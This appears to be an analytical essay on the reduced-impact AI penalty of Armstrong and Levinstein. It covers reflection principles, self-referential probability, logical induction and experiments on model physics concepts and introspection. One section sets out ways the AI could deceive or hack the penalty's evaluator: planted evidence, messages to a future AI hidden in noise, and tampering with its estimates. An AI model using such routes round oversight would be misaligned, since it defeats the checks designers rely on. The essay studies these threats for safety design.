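Philosophers and logicians also use the name "reflection principle", for different things. In logic, it is the statement that whatever a given theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic can't prove this about itself in general. In philosophy, it usually means a rule that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

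Cr₀(A) is how confident you are in A now, and Cr₁(A) is how confident you will be later. If you know that tomorrow you will be 70% confident of rain at the weekend, you should be 70% confident today. If you don't know how confident you will be, your confidence now should equal the average of the levels you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

Armstrong's assumption concerns only prediction, whereas van Fraassen's rule concerns agreement. A sceptic may be able to predict exactly what an astrologer will say without believing it. Similarly, P′ can calculate the penalty without agreeing with P, because the formula uses whatever numbers P would give. But the result that the penalty equals 1 + χ² also requires agreement, because it assumes that P′ gives the slices the same weights as P does. In the cleaned-moon example, the ratio fell below 1 because P′ predicted P's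 numbers correctly but knew they were wrong. It therefore matters when it is rational to defer to a stronger reasoner.

### When it is rational to defer

Van Fraassen's rule has well-known counterexamples, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts into six types. In one, you know you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident you can fly by flapping your arms. You shouldn't become 99% confident now. In another, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget it. Later you will remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the sirens.

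Briggs shows that the rule holds, given some idealizing assumptions, for someone who is certain of two things about their future self:

- it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, meaning that it will move to the probabilities they now assign on the assumption of what it learns;
- what it takes itself to have learned will be true.

Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs also gives a version with a correction:

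Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how much you expect the later opinion to exceed what the evidence supports. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he can convince you completely even when he is guessing. If you learn that you will become certain of heads, you should be 95% confident of heads now, with 90% from the chance that he knows and 5% from the chance that he guesses correctly. Your later certainty will exceed that by 0.05, so D is 0.05.

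Since P is an idealised version of P′, P′ can reasonably expect P to update properly. Noise in S need not break the second condition, as long as P knows that the data are noisy. P′ might also hope that any mistakes P makes will balance out. Briggs discusses *Reflections on reflection* (Green and Hitchcock, 1994), which defends van Fraassen's rule along these lines. Its example is a "Rational Joe", who doesn't think he is infallible but expects to overestimate his evidence as much as he underestimates it, so he can trust his future opinions on average.

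This doesn't carry over to Armstrong's penalty, because errors in the denominator of a ratio don't cancel. Suppose the AI leaves no trace, so the scorch mark has a probability of 0.01 either way. P's estimate given X is correct, but its estimate given ¬X is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0199. The estimate given ¬X is right on average, but the expected ratio is about 50 instead of 1. The same calculation applies if P is accurate but P′ is unsure which of the two estimates P would give. This gives some support to Armstrong's expectation that errors would tend to leave the AI idle. It doesn't help with a systematic error, such as the one about the disguised probe.

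Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes between deferring to someone's information and deferring to their judgment. A drunk weather forecaster may have all the relevant data and still draw the wrong conclusions, while a sober one may reason perfectly but not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt the sober forecaster's low probability of rain, but you should ask what she would think if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a "guru", and uses "expert" for one whose opinions you simply adopt. A future self who has forgotten something is also a guru. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, handles forgetting with a separate, backward-looking rule.

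In Elga's terms, P′ should treat P as a guru. P′ is based on knowledge of which action the AI is taking, while P is based only on the background and what can be inferred from it. P′ should therefore match P's forecast of the slice conditional on that action. The formula instead uses P's forecast conditional on the AI being on, and the two forecasts can differ, as they did when the AI cleaned the moon.

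Elga also thinks complete deference is rarely appropriate. If a forecaster you trust is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that she has gone crazy. Deciding when to defer is harder for P′ because it can only estimate P's conclusions. If it estimates that P would reach a bizarre conclusion, P may have understood something that P′ missed, or P′ may have estimated P badly.

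Levinstein, Armstrong's co-author, later worked on another problem with deference. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) considers "modest" experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure of this. Under van Fraassen's rule, if you assume that this person is the expert, you should adopt all of their opinions, including the 70%. But that assumption makes you 100% sure that they are the expert, so you can't follow the rule with someone you think may be a modest expert.

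A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. For example, suppose that one of two possibilities, a and b, is true, and an adviser always gives 80% to the false one. If the adviser learned that these were the expert's opinions, they could work out which possibility was true, so the repaired rule lets you defer to them. But anyone who let this adviser choose between a bet on a and a bet on b would lose every time.

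Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that for any quantity Y and threshold t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate of Y is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t.

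This seems a sensible standard for P′, but it doesn't guarantee the calibration that the chi-squared result needs. In one of their examples, you think a and b are equally likely. The expert's probability for a is 90% if a is true and 20% if b is true. You should defer to this expert, who is closer to the truth than you in both cases. But you expect the expert's probability for a to be 55%, while yours is 50%. If P is modest, P′ could properly defer to it and still weigh the slices differently, so the expected ratio need not equal 1 + χ² exactly.

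P′ needs to trust P only about which traces an AI would leave in S. This is a narrower subject than the whole future, although it includes almost anything an AI might do. *Local Trust* illustrates this kind of limited trust with a weather service whose forecasts you should use when deciding whether to take an umbrella, but should probably ignore if it starts predicting stock prices ten years ahead.

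### Reading the slice a little at a time

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that P, if given the whole slice, might always detect the AI, however little the AI did. Their solution is to give P the data bit by bit and see how much it needs to detect the AI. An AI that optimises the world will probably leave traces everywhere, so P should detect it early. If the AI changes very little, P should need much more data.

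They write g^ρ for a random sample containing a fraction ρ of the data in the slice. R is the smallest ρ for which either of these holds:

E′[ P(g^ρ|X,b) / P(g^ρ|¬X,b) ] > 10

E′[ P(g^ρ|¬X,b) / P(g^ρ|X,b) ] > 10

They admit the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. Because the second condition inverts the ratio, strong evidence that the AI was off also counts as a difference. That should make cleaning the moon less attractive.

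Suppose a slice contains a million independent pieces of data, each affected by the AI as the moon rock was. If the AI changes each probability from 0.5 to 0.6, every piece that P reads multiplies the expected ratio by 1.04, and the ratio passes 10 after 59 pieces. If the AI changes each probability to 0.99 instead, the ratio passes 10 after four pieces. R is therefore 0.000059 for the weaker influence and 0.000004 for the stronger one.

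As printed, then, R gets smaller as the impact gets larger. Suppose the AI's only trace is the possible scorch mark, which gives an expected ratio of about 25 if P reads the right piece of data. P then needs about 37% of the slice before the average passes 10, so R is 0.37. If the designers put this R into U = u − μR, the penalty for one possible scorch mark would be far larger than the penalty for altering the whole slice.

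The designers have to invert R, and the choice of method matters. If the penalty is 1 − R, it is 0.63 for the scorch mark and almost exactly 1 for the strongest influence. An AI that has already left a mark on the moon would then incur little extra penalty for taking over the world. With 1/R, the penalties are about 2.7 and 250,000, which is much closer to what the designers intend. They also need a rule for an AI that stays below the threshold even when P reads everything. No value of ρ meets either condition in that case, so R is undefined, even though this is the AI they want.

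Averaging the ratio has another problem. Suppose the AI leaves a single buried note, signed and dated, that makes its existence a million times more probable. If the average also covers which data P happens to read, the average passes 10 when P has about a one-in-100,000 chance of finding the note. R is then 0.000009, which falls between the values for the two influences that altered the whole slice. The designers could instead ask how much data P needs for an even chance of detecting the AI, which for the note would be half the slice.

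### Could the AI mislead P?

A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* described the slice as "a channel for P' to trick or brick P". Since the AI influences what S contains, it could fill S with something harmful to whoever reads it. The commenter's examples were a message that would persuade P to lie, an even more powerful AI that would break out when P examined the data, and an arrangement of matter that would turn into attacking nanotechnology in any physical copy of S. The AI could spend 49 years making itself smarter and the last year preparing its attack, and a longer delay would only give it more time.

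Armstrong answered that P is "a theoretical, platonic construction", so nothing can attack it physically. He also didn't think the AI could build an agent more powerful than P, which has arbitrary amounts of power and one very specific task. To protect P from bribes and threats, the designers could make it care only about the output of its computation, not the real world.

The commenter accepted that P is an abstraction but still thought the AI could exploit P's reasoning. If P is a complete Bayesian update on S, the AI could look for weaknesses in P's priors or in the method itself, perhaps an inductive counterpart to the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for deduction. The AI might also convince P that a different project had built a similar AI and that this one had never been turned on. Armstrong thought that barriers like those he had proposed against acausal trade could prevent this kind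 of deception, and said he would think about the other ideas.

The chi-squared result is a more direct answer to the story about another project. If P accurately describes how the AI behaves, P(S|X,B) already includes the possibility that the AI planted the evidence. The expected ratio then can't be less than 1, and it equals 1 only if the same evidence is just as common in worlds where the AI stayed off. The trick therefore works only if P is wrong about what the AI would do.

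However, P may have good reason to think another project would have produced the same traces. Suppose that if this AI had stayed off, a rival would have had a 50% chance of taking over the world and leaving an identical slice. A takeover by this AI then has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, only 1 above the minimum. The penalty is low because the baseline is already so bad, not because the AI has deceived P.

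The AI could also exploit the noise, which blurs P's view of the slice but not the world itself. One reader suggested that the AI could leave an AI in the far future a message too subtle for P to detect. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let P detect a message written in details finer than the noise. Armstrong replied that this would require a dangerous AI in the far future, which would be very bad anyway. Another reader worried that the AI might quietly alter the chances of later AI development, and proposed a second slice at sixty years to catch biases that P had missed in the first. Armstrong liked the idea and suggested making the slice thick enough to cover the whole decade.

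Armstrong did think the commenter's general point was worth considering, since something might hack P′ if it isn't secure. P′ runs on a physical machine, and its estimates are the only way the penalty affects the AI. An attacker could therefore interfere with the penalty by changing P′'s estimates about P, without deceiving P itself.

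## What logic lets a reasoner believe about itself

P′ and P are versions of the same probability module, so when P′ estimates what P would conclude, it comes close to forming beliefs about itself. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a system able to make statements about itself can easily run into contradictions. Their results, and newer ones about probability, limit how accurately a reasoner can know its own beliefs and how far it can confirm that they are reliable.

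### A sentence about its own probability

Let Pr(S) be the probability a reasoner assigns to a sentence S, and let G be the sentence "Pr(G) is below 1". A formal language that can express arithmetic can number its own sentences and use the numbers as names. The diagonal lemma, a standard result, then supplies a sentence that is true exactly when its own number has a chosen property, such as a probability below 1.

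Now suppose that the reasoner knows its own probabilities exactly. There are two cases:

- If Pr(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is 1. That would make G false, so the reasoner is certain that G is false, and Pr(G) is 0.
- If Pr(G) is below 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 1. But that is the sentence G itself, so Pr(G) is 1.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so a reasoner with consistent probabilities can't have exact self-knowledge.

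No contradiction arises if the reasoner always knows when it is certain of something but doesn't always know when it isn't. Pr(G) = 1 is still impossible, so Pr(G) must be below 1. This makes G true, but the reasoner isn't certain of G.

The contradiction returns if the reasoner can prove that it has this half. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study a minimal set of axioms for probabilities that apply to sentences about probability. They combine the usual finite rules of probability with a rule that whatever the system proves gets probability 1. If we add the axiom that whenever the reasoner is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain, the system can go through the argument above and prove G. It must then give G probability 1, which the argument has just excluded.

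The same axioms conflict with van Fraassen's rule for deferring to one's later opinions, even when "later" means now:

Pr(A | Pr(A) = r) = r

Van Fraassen thought this version uncontroversial, but it leads to a contradiction. If the reasoner gives "Pr(G) = 1" a positive probability, the rule makes G certain on the assumption that Pr(G) = 1, yet G is false on that assumption. So the reasoner must give "Pr(G) = 1" a probability of 0, and therefore give G a probability of 1. The system has now proved that Pr(G) = 1, so it must be certain of a claim to which it gave a probability of 0. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that this also counts against the rule for later opinions, since someone who learns nothing overnight may have the same probabilities tomorrow.

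### Tarski on truth and Löb on proof

Tarski's theorem shows that if a language can express arithmetic, no formula in it picks out exactly the language's true sentences. With such a formula, one could construct the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. A reasoner therefore can't define truth for its whole language within that language. One response is to define truth in a richer language. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false, but then many sentences that aren't paradoxical also lose their truth values.

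Provability is different, because checking a proof is a mechanical process that arithmetic can describe. A system can therefore express "I can prove A". But by Löb's theorem, it can prove "if I can prove A, then A is true" only if it can already prove A.

If a system could prove that any proof it has of "1 + 1 = 3" is correct, then by Löb's theorem it could prove "1 + 1 = 3", and so would be inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are correct only if it can prove the statement itself. This prevents it from proving that it is reliable in general, or that a stronger system that can prove everything it can is reliable. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle to trusting more powerful reasoners.

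### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

In March 2013, some months before Armstrong posted the comet design, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász released a draft of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had hosted the work, published an excerpt. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain its own probability function if the reasoner's knowledge of that function is very slightly inexact. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, the paper requires that

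if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1

The reasoner can thus know each of its probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not always the exact value.

Take the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 0.3". If the reasoner gave it a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that the sentence was false, so the probability would have to be 0. If it gave 0.2, it would be certain that the sentence was true, so the probability would have to be 1. Only 0.3 avoids such a contradiction. The reasoner is then certain that the probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't know on which side of 0.3. It gives a 30% chance to the value being very slightly below 0.3, which matches the probability it gives the sentence.

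The original sentence G now gets probability 1. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is below 1, but also certain that it is above 0.999, or any other number below 1 that one could name.

*Walkthrough of definability of truth* sketches the proof that such probabilities exist. The proof starts with any coherent assignment of probabilities, meaning one that amounts to a weighted mixture of complete and consistent descriptions of a world. It then takes every true statement about that assignment of the form "Pr(A) lies strictly between a and b", and collects all the coherent assignments that give each of these statements probability 1. The original assignment will usually not be among them, because it may not give probability 1 to true statements about its own probabilities. The aim is to find an assignment that belongs to its own collection.

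Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own collection if certain conditions hold. One condition is that if a sequence of assignments converges, and partners chosen from their collections also converge, the limit of the partners must belong to the collection of the limit. This is why the inequalities have to be strict. If the probabilities assigned to A approach 0.3, they eventually all lie between 0.29 and 0.31, so the partners from then on must be certain that Pr(A) lies in that range. But the probabilities may all be below 0.3, so the partners need not be certain that "Pr(A) is at least 0.3", even though this is true at the limit.

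The theorem gives no method for finding the assignment. The resulting reasoner also can't know how good its self-knowledge is, because being certain of the general statement that it satisfies the scheme would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends this limit by showing that the reasoner can't assign even a tiny positive probability to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy an internal version of the scheme. That rules out starting with a small probability for the claim and strengthening it by repeated conditioning.

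### Why no program can compute such probabilities

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines which probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic a computer could work out. Its results show that the algorithm missing from the 2013 paper cannot exist, at least when the background theory includes ordinary arithmetic.

They require only that every provable sentence have probability 1 and that, when two sentences are provably incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true equal the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a program could compute such probabilities to any precision. It could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, keeping either each sentence or its negation, since at least one of the two always has a positive probability together with the sentences already kept. The program would generate a complete and consistent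 theory containing the standard axioms of arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies no program can do.

The difficulty comes from assuming that the reasoner assigns probability 1 to every theorem, however long the proof. This assumption rules out a computable reasoner even without self-reference or a paradoxical sentence. A program can approach such probabilities in the limit, but Mercier and colleagues consider them useless in practice because its output never shows how close it has come.

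Under a stronger assumption, the Gaifman condition, no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities. The condition requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. This seems natural if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, but together with the axioms of arithmetic it forces every arithmetical truth to have probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. A formula that defined the probabilities would then also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

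Cieśliński and colleagues add nearly the same condition to their axioms. The resulting system is consistent, but it can prove that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that it doesn't. They regard this as almost as bad as inconsistency. The 2013 reasoner also violates the condition if its theory includes the usual facts about real numbers. It is certain that Pr(G) is less than 1, and therefore that the gap is larger than 1/n for some n, but for each particular n it is certain that the gap is smaller than 1/n.

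### A reasoner that learns to trust itself

P′ is a bounded program, so it can't know every theorem. It must also be uncertain about logical facts, since P's output for a fully specified slice is a matter of calculation, like a distant digit of π. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

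*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners in this position. It treats each logical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for that sentence on a given day as the share's price. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

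This standard makes the reasoner learn patterns before it can prove them. If it kept underpricing a recognisable series of theorems, a trader could profit by buying them all and waiting for the proofs. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the reasoner learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet the standard. The algorithm avoids the result of Mercier and colleagues because it becomes fully consistent only in the limit.

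A logical inductor also learns about its own probabilities. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show that if its probabilities for an efficiently generated series of sentences stay clearly inside certain bounds, it becomes nearly certain that they do. For a daily series of sentences of the form "today's probability of this sentence is below 0.5", the probabilities converge on 0.5, so the reasoner ends up close to the threshold and unsure which side it is on, as in the 2013 result.

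Trust in later beliefs is harder to state. A logical inductor's probabilities roughly equal the average it expects to give later, as van Fraassen's rule requires, but a reasoner can follow this rule and still completely distrust its later beliefs. Suppose you give A a probability of 50% and think that by tomorrow you will have worked out whether A is true but reversed the answer, so you will be certain A is true if it is false, and certain it is false if it is true. The average probability you expect to give A tomorrow is still 50%, the same as today.

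A better condition would be that your current probability for A, given that your later probability for A will be above p, is at least p. This condition fails when A is the liar sentence "my later probability for A will be below p", because learning that the later probability will be above p tells you that A is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the threshold. Let n be today, and let f(n) be the later day. Let T be 1 if the sentence Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let I measure whether the probability on day f(n) is above pₙ, but instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at pₙ, I rises steadily over a small range of width δₙ. Their theorem is

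Eₙ[T × I] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[I]

where Eₙ is today's expectation and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. The sentences, thresholds and widths must come from series that a polynomial-time program can generate, and there is a mild condition on how quickly one can calculate f(n). In other words, across the futures in which the reasoner will be more than 90% confident, weighted by I, today's reasoner expects the sentence to be true at least about 90% of the time.

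The blur works because the liar's later price ends up very close to the threshold. Suppose I rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the price goes from 0.9 to 0.91, and the liar's later price is 0.90001. The liar is false in this case, but the case hardly counts because I is only 0.001.

None of this guarantees much about a single decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and its properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. A reasoner could set its prices at random for the first million days and still meet the standard, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days. The AI in the comet story has an hour, and it asks what P would conclude from a future slice it will never see, so a proof is unlikely to arrive in time to correct its estimate.

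### Where the penalty becomes a liar

The reflection principle in Armstrong's design avoids some of these limits. P′ has to predict P's answers but doesn't have to prove that P is reliable, so Löb's theorem is not a direct obstacle unless the AI also has to certify a rewritten version of itself. P′ can also consider the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 0.3" without trouble, because the sentence is about the probability P assigns, not the one P′ assigns.

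But P has to forecast a world that contains P′, and what P′ does there depends on its estimate of P. This can recreate the liar. Suppose the AI can stay idle, which scores 0, or do a job that scores 0.9 and is sure to leave a scorch mark on the moon. Without the AI, the mark has a 1% chance of appearing. Let m be the probability that P gives to the AI doing the job. If the mark appears, the penalty ratio is

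(m + 0.01(1 − m)) / 0.01 = 1 + 99m

If the AI stays idle, the expected ratio is 1 whatever m is. With μ at 1, doing the job therefore scores 0.9 − (1 + 99m) and staying idle scores −1, so doing the job scores higher if m is below about 0.009. If P′ always estimated m correctly, "the AI does the job" would be true exactly when P assigned it a probability below about 0.9%.

P avoids the contradiction because the AI acts on P′'s estimate of P's answer, not on the answer itself. P has almost unlimited time and a copy of the AI's program, so it can run P′ and see what the AI will do. If P′ is sure that P predicts idleness, the AI does the job, and if P′ is sure that P predicts the job, the AI stays idle. P predicts the AI's behavior correctly in both cases, so P′ is wrong about P. P′ can avoid being confidently wrong only by staying unsure, with an estimate near 0.9%, as a logical inductor learns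 to do with liar sentences.

Suppose a takeover would produce a slice that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring without the AI. The same calculation puts the tipping point at about one in a trillion, so the penalty deters a takeover if P assigns it even a slightly higher probability. But P′ has to distinguish one in a trillion from zero. If it infers that P assigns a high probability to the AI behaving well, and rounds the probability of a takeover down to zero, the penalty disappears. The theorems about logical inductors don't help here, because they make the difference between two probabilities small, while the penalty depends on their ratio. An error of one in a billion would be a thousand times larger than the tipping point.

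### Predicting one's own choice

Armstrong's formula may already avoid this loop, because it takes the expectation given the action a. If P′ assigns high probability to P having foreseen whatever the AI does, the estimate of P should change with each action the AI considers. Given that the AI does the job, m is close to 1 and the expected ratio is about 100, whereas given that it stays idle, m is close to 0 and the ratio is 1. The AI therefore stays idle, as P predicts.

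This reasoning is at issue in Newcomb's problem, where a choice is evidence of a reliable predictor's earlier forecast but doesn't cause it. The causal reading solved the problems with solar storms and the gas, but here it would treat P's forecast as fixed while the AI considers its options, which would bring the loop back. The designers may therefore need causal reasoning about the switch and evidential reasoning about the AI's own actions.

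The evidential approach has its own difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent knows that it will take the $10, taking the $5 has a probability of zero, and the expected result of taking it is zero divided by zero. As P′ gets better at predicting its own choice, it provides less information about the alternatives.

Logic can even lead such an agent to take the $5. Suppose the agent searches for proofs of what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let A be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent could prove A, it would take the $5. The first half of A would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of A would make A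 true. The agent can prove this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove A. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

For the comet AI, staying idle could be the neglected $10. If P′ falsely predicted that idleness would bring a huge penalty, the AI would never stay idle and so would never discover the error.

Adding a little uncertainty avoids the division by zero but doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it asks what would happen if it went right, it pictures itself as insane. Similarly, if, under P′, only a hardware fault could make the AI stay idle, the forecast for idleness describes a broken AI. The baseline doesn't have this problem, because the AI doesn't choose whether the switch works.

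Demski and Garrabrant also consider making the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns the real consequences. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it may treat those occasions as special cases and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But designers can't let an AI that could take over the solar system try every action even once.

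## Tests of physical understanding and self-prediction in trained models

Armstrong had no suitable AI to test, so he could only assume that his agent would understand physics and that P′ could estimate what P would conclude. Researchers can now test limited versions of both assumptions on trained neural networks. Some of the most useful physics experiments involve orbits, because they can distinguish a network that only predicts where a planet will go from one that also has a concept of the force moving the planet.

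### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to predict the next position in simulated sequences of planetary positions. They used ten million sequences, from solar systems with a sun and up to ten planets. The network's predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when forecasting a hundred steps ahead.

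Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, which also applies to many things other than orbits. To test whether their network had learned such a law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on a new task) to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. A network that already calculated something like force should need only a few examples to learn what to output, but this network's answers were poor.

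Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. According to Newton, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they instead gave a simple prediction method the true physical state, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

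Experiments with the board game Othello suggest more clearly what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were almost always legal. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. On new tasks, they also tended to treat different boards as alike if the legal next moves were the same. Training had rewarded them for predicting moves, which they could do without distinguishing every board.

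### Why the penalty needs the concept

Like Vafa and colleagues, the designers of a reduced-impact AI would have to rely on the agent to extend a concept, here X, beyond the examples they can give it. If the agent groups situations by what it expects to observe next, it may put "the AI never ran" together with "the AI ran and left the room looking undisturbed". Because switch failures are so rare, even a few such mistakes would almost remove the penalty.

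The agent also has to forecast the results of actions that nobody has taken. Suppose a laser pushes a comet off its orbit. A forecaster that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions will include many from before the laser fired, so its prediction will be too close to the old path. A forecaster that calculates the force from the comet's latest positions can predict the new path once the laser stops. The two forecasters might score about the same on undisturbed orbits.

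### Getting a network to represent force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, includes both kinds of forecaster. Liu and colleagues first blame the way the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that training only partly corrected this. A circular orbit was still a fuzzy cloud in the network's internal representation, which made it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces.

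They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. A linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity, then measured how well one could read off the force or the shape of the ellipse. In this table, 1 is a perfect reading:

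| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented force almost perfectly, but with a hundred it represented the ellipse instead. Wentworth and Lorell describe the possibility that successful predictors can have very different internal structures, and these networks are an example. The hundred-position network forecast more accurately because fitting a whole curve makes it less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant rejecting the one that represented force better.

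This is partly encouraging for Armstrong, since an ordinary transformer learned a physical concept after fairly small changes to its design. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's laws need no more, and they could look for force only because they knew what it was. Designers who want a concept to survive the discovery of new physics don't have this advantage.

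The problem was also easier than the original because each system had a single planet and a sun that never changed, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A probe can also find information that a network doesn't use, which is one reason Vafa and colleagues tested how their network learned new tasks. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents force will perform better in situations unlike its training data.

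Large language models also have the advantage of having read about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems, along with ten true values of the force in each. The prompt called these values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor. The test was small and all three models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models. But it does suggest that designers shouldn't rely on an AI being able to define X correctly when asked, because the AI may not apply that definition when it calculates the penalty.

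### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Experiments on self-prediction usually compare a model with an outside predictor that has the same evidence. If the model does better, it may have "privileged access", meaning information about itself that isn't available from its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model was more accurate.

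Later results are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without any such fine-tuning. It compared each model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities that the model and a nearly identical one assign to strings of text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the answers did not match the model's own probabilities better than the other model's. A model may predict itself well simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles other models.

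For Armstrong's purposes, it doesn't matter whether a correct estimate comes from introspection or from resemblance. P′ could estimate P's answer by working out its own, as long as the two usually agree. But P has vastly more time and memory than P′, and resemblance is least useful when that difference changes the answer, which is also when the AI most needs an estimate of P.

Some evidence suggests that models have self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the unrelated models were stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they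 have access to their own learned abstractions. It adds that this doesn't require explicit awareness of how they process information.

Apparent self-knowledge can also come from clues in the text. An early study found that, after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) checked this by asking other models to guess the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the result was that models judged by style. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

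Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in experiments where a model predicts a label calculated from its own internal activity. In one experiment, they gave a model a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly it competed with what the model learned in training. The model then had to say which of three groups a case belonged to. In one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier given only a representation of two of the names involved, and nothing from the models' later processing, scored 50% and 57%.

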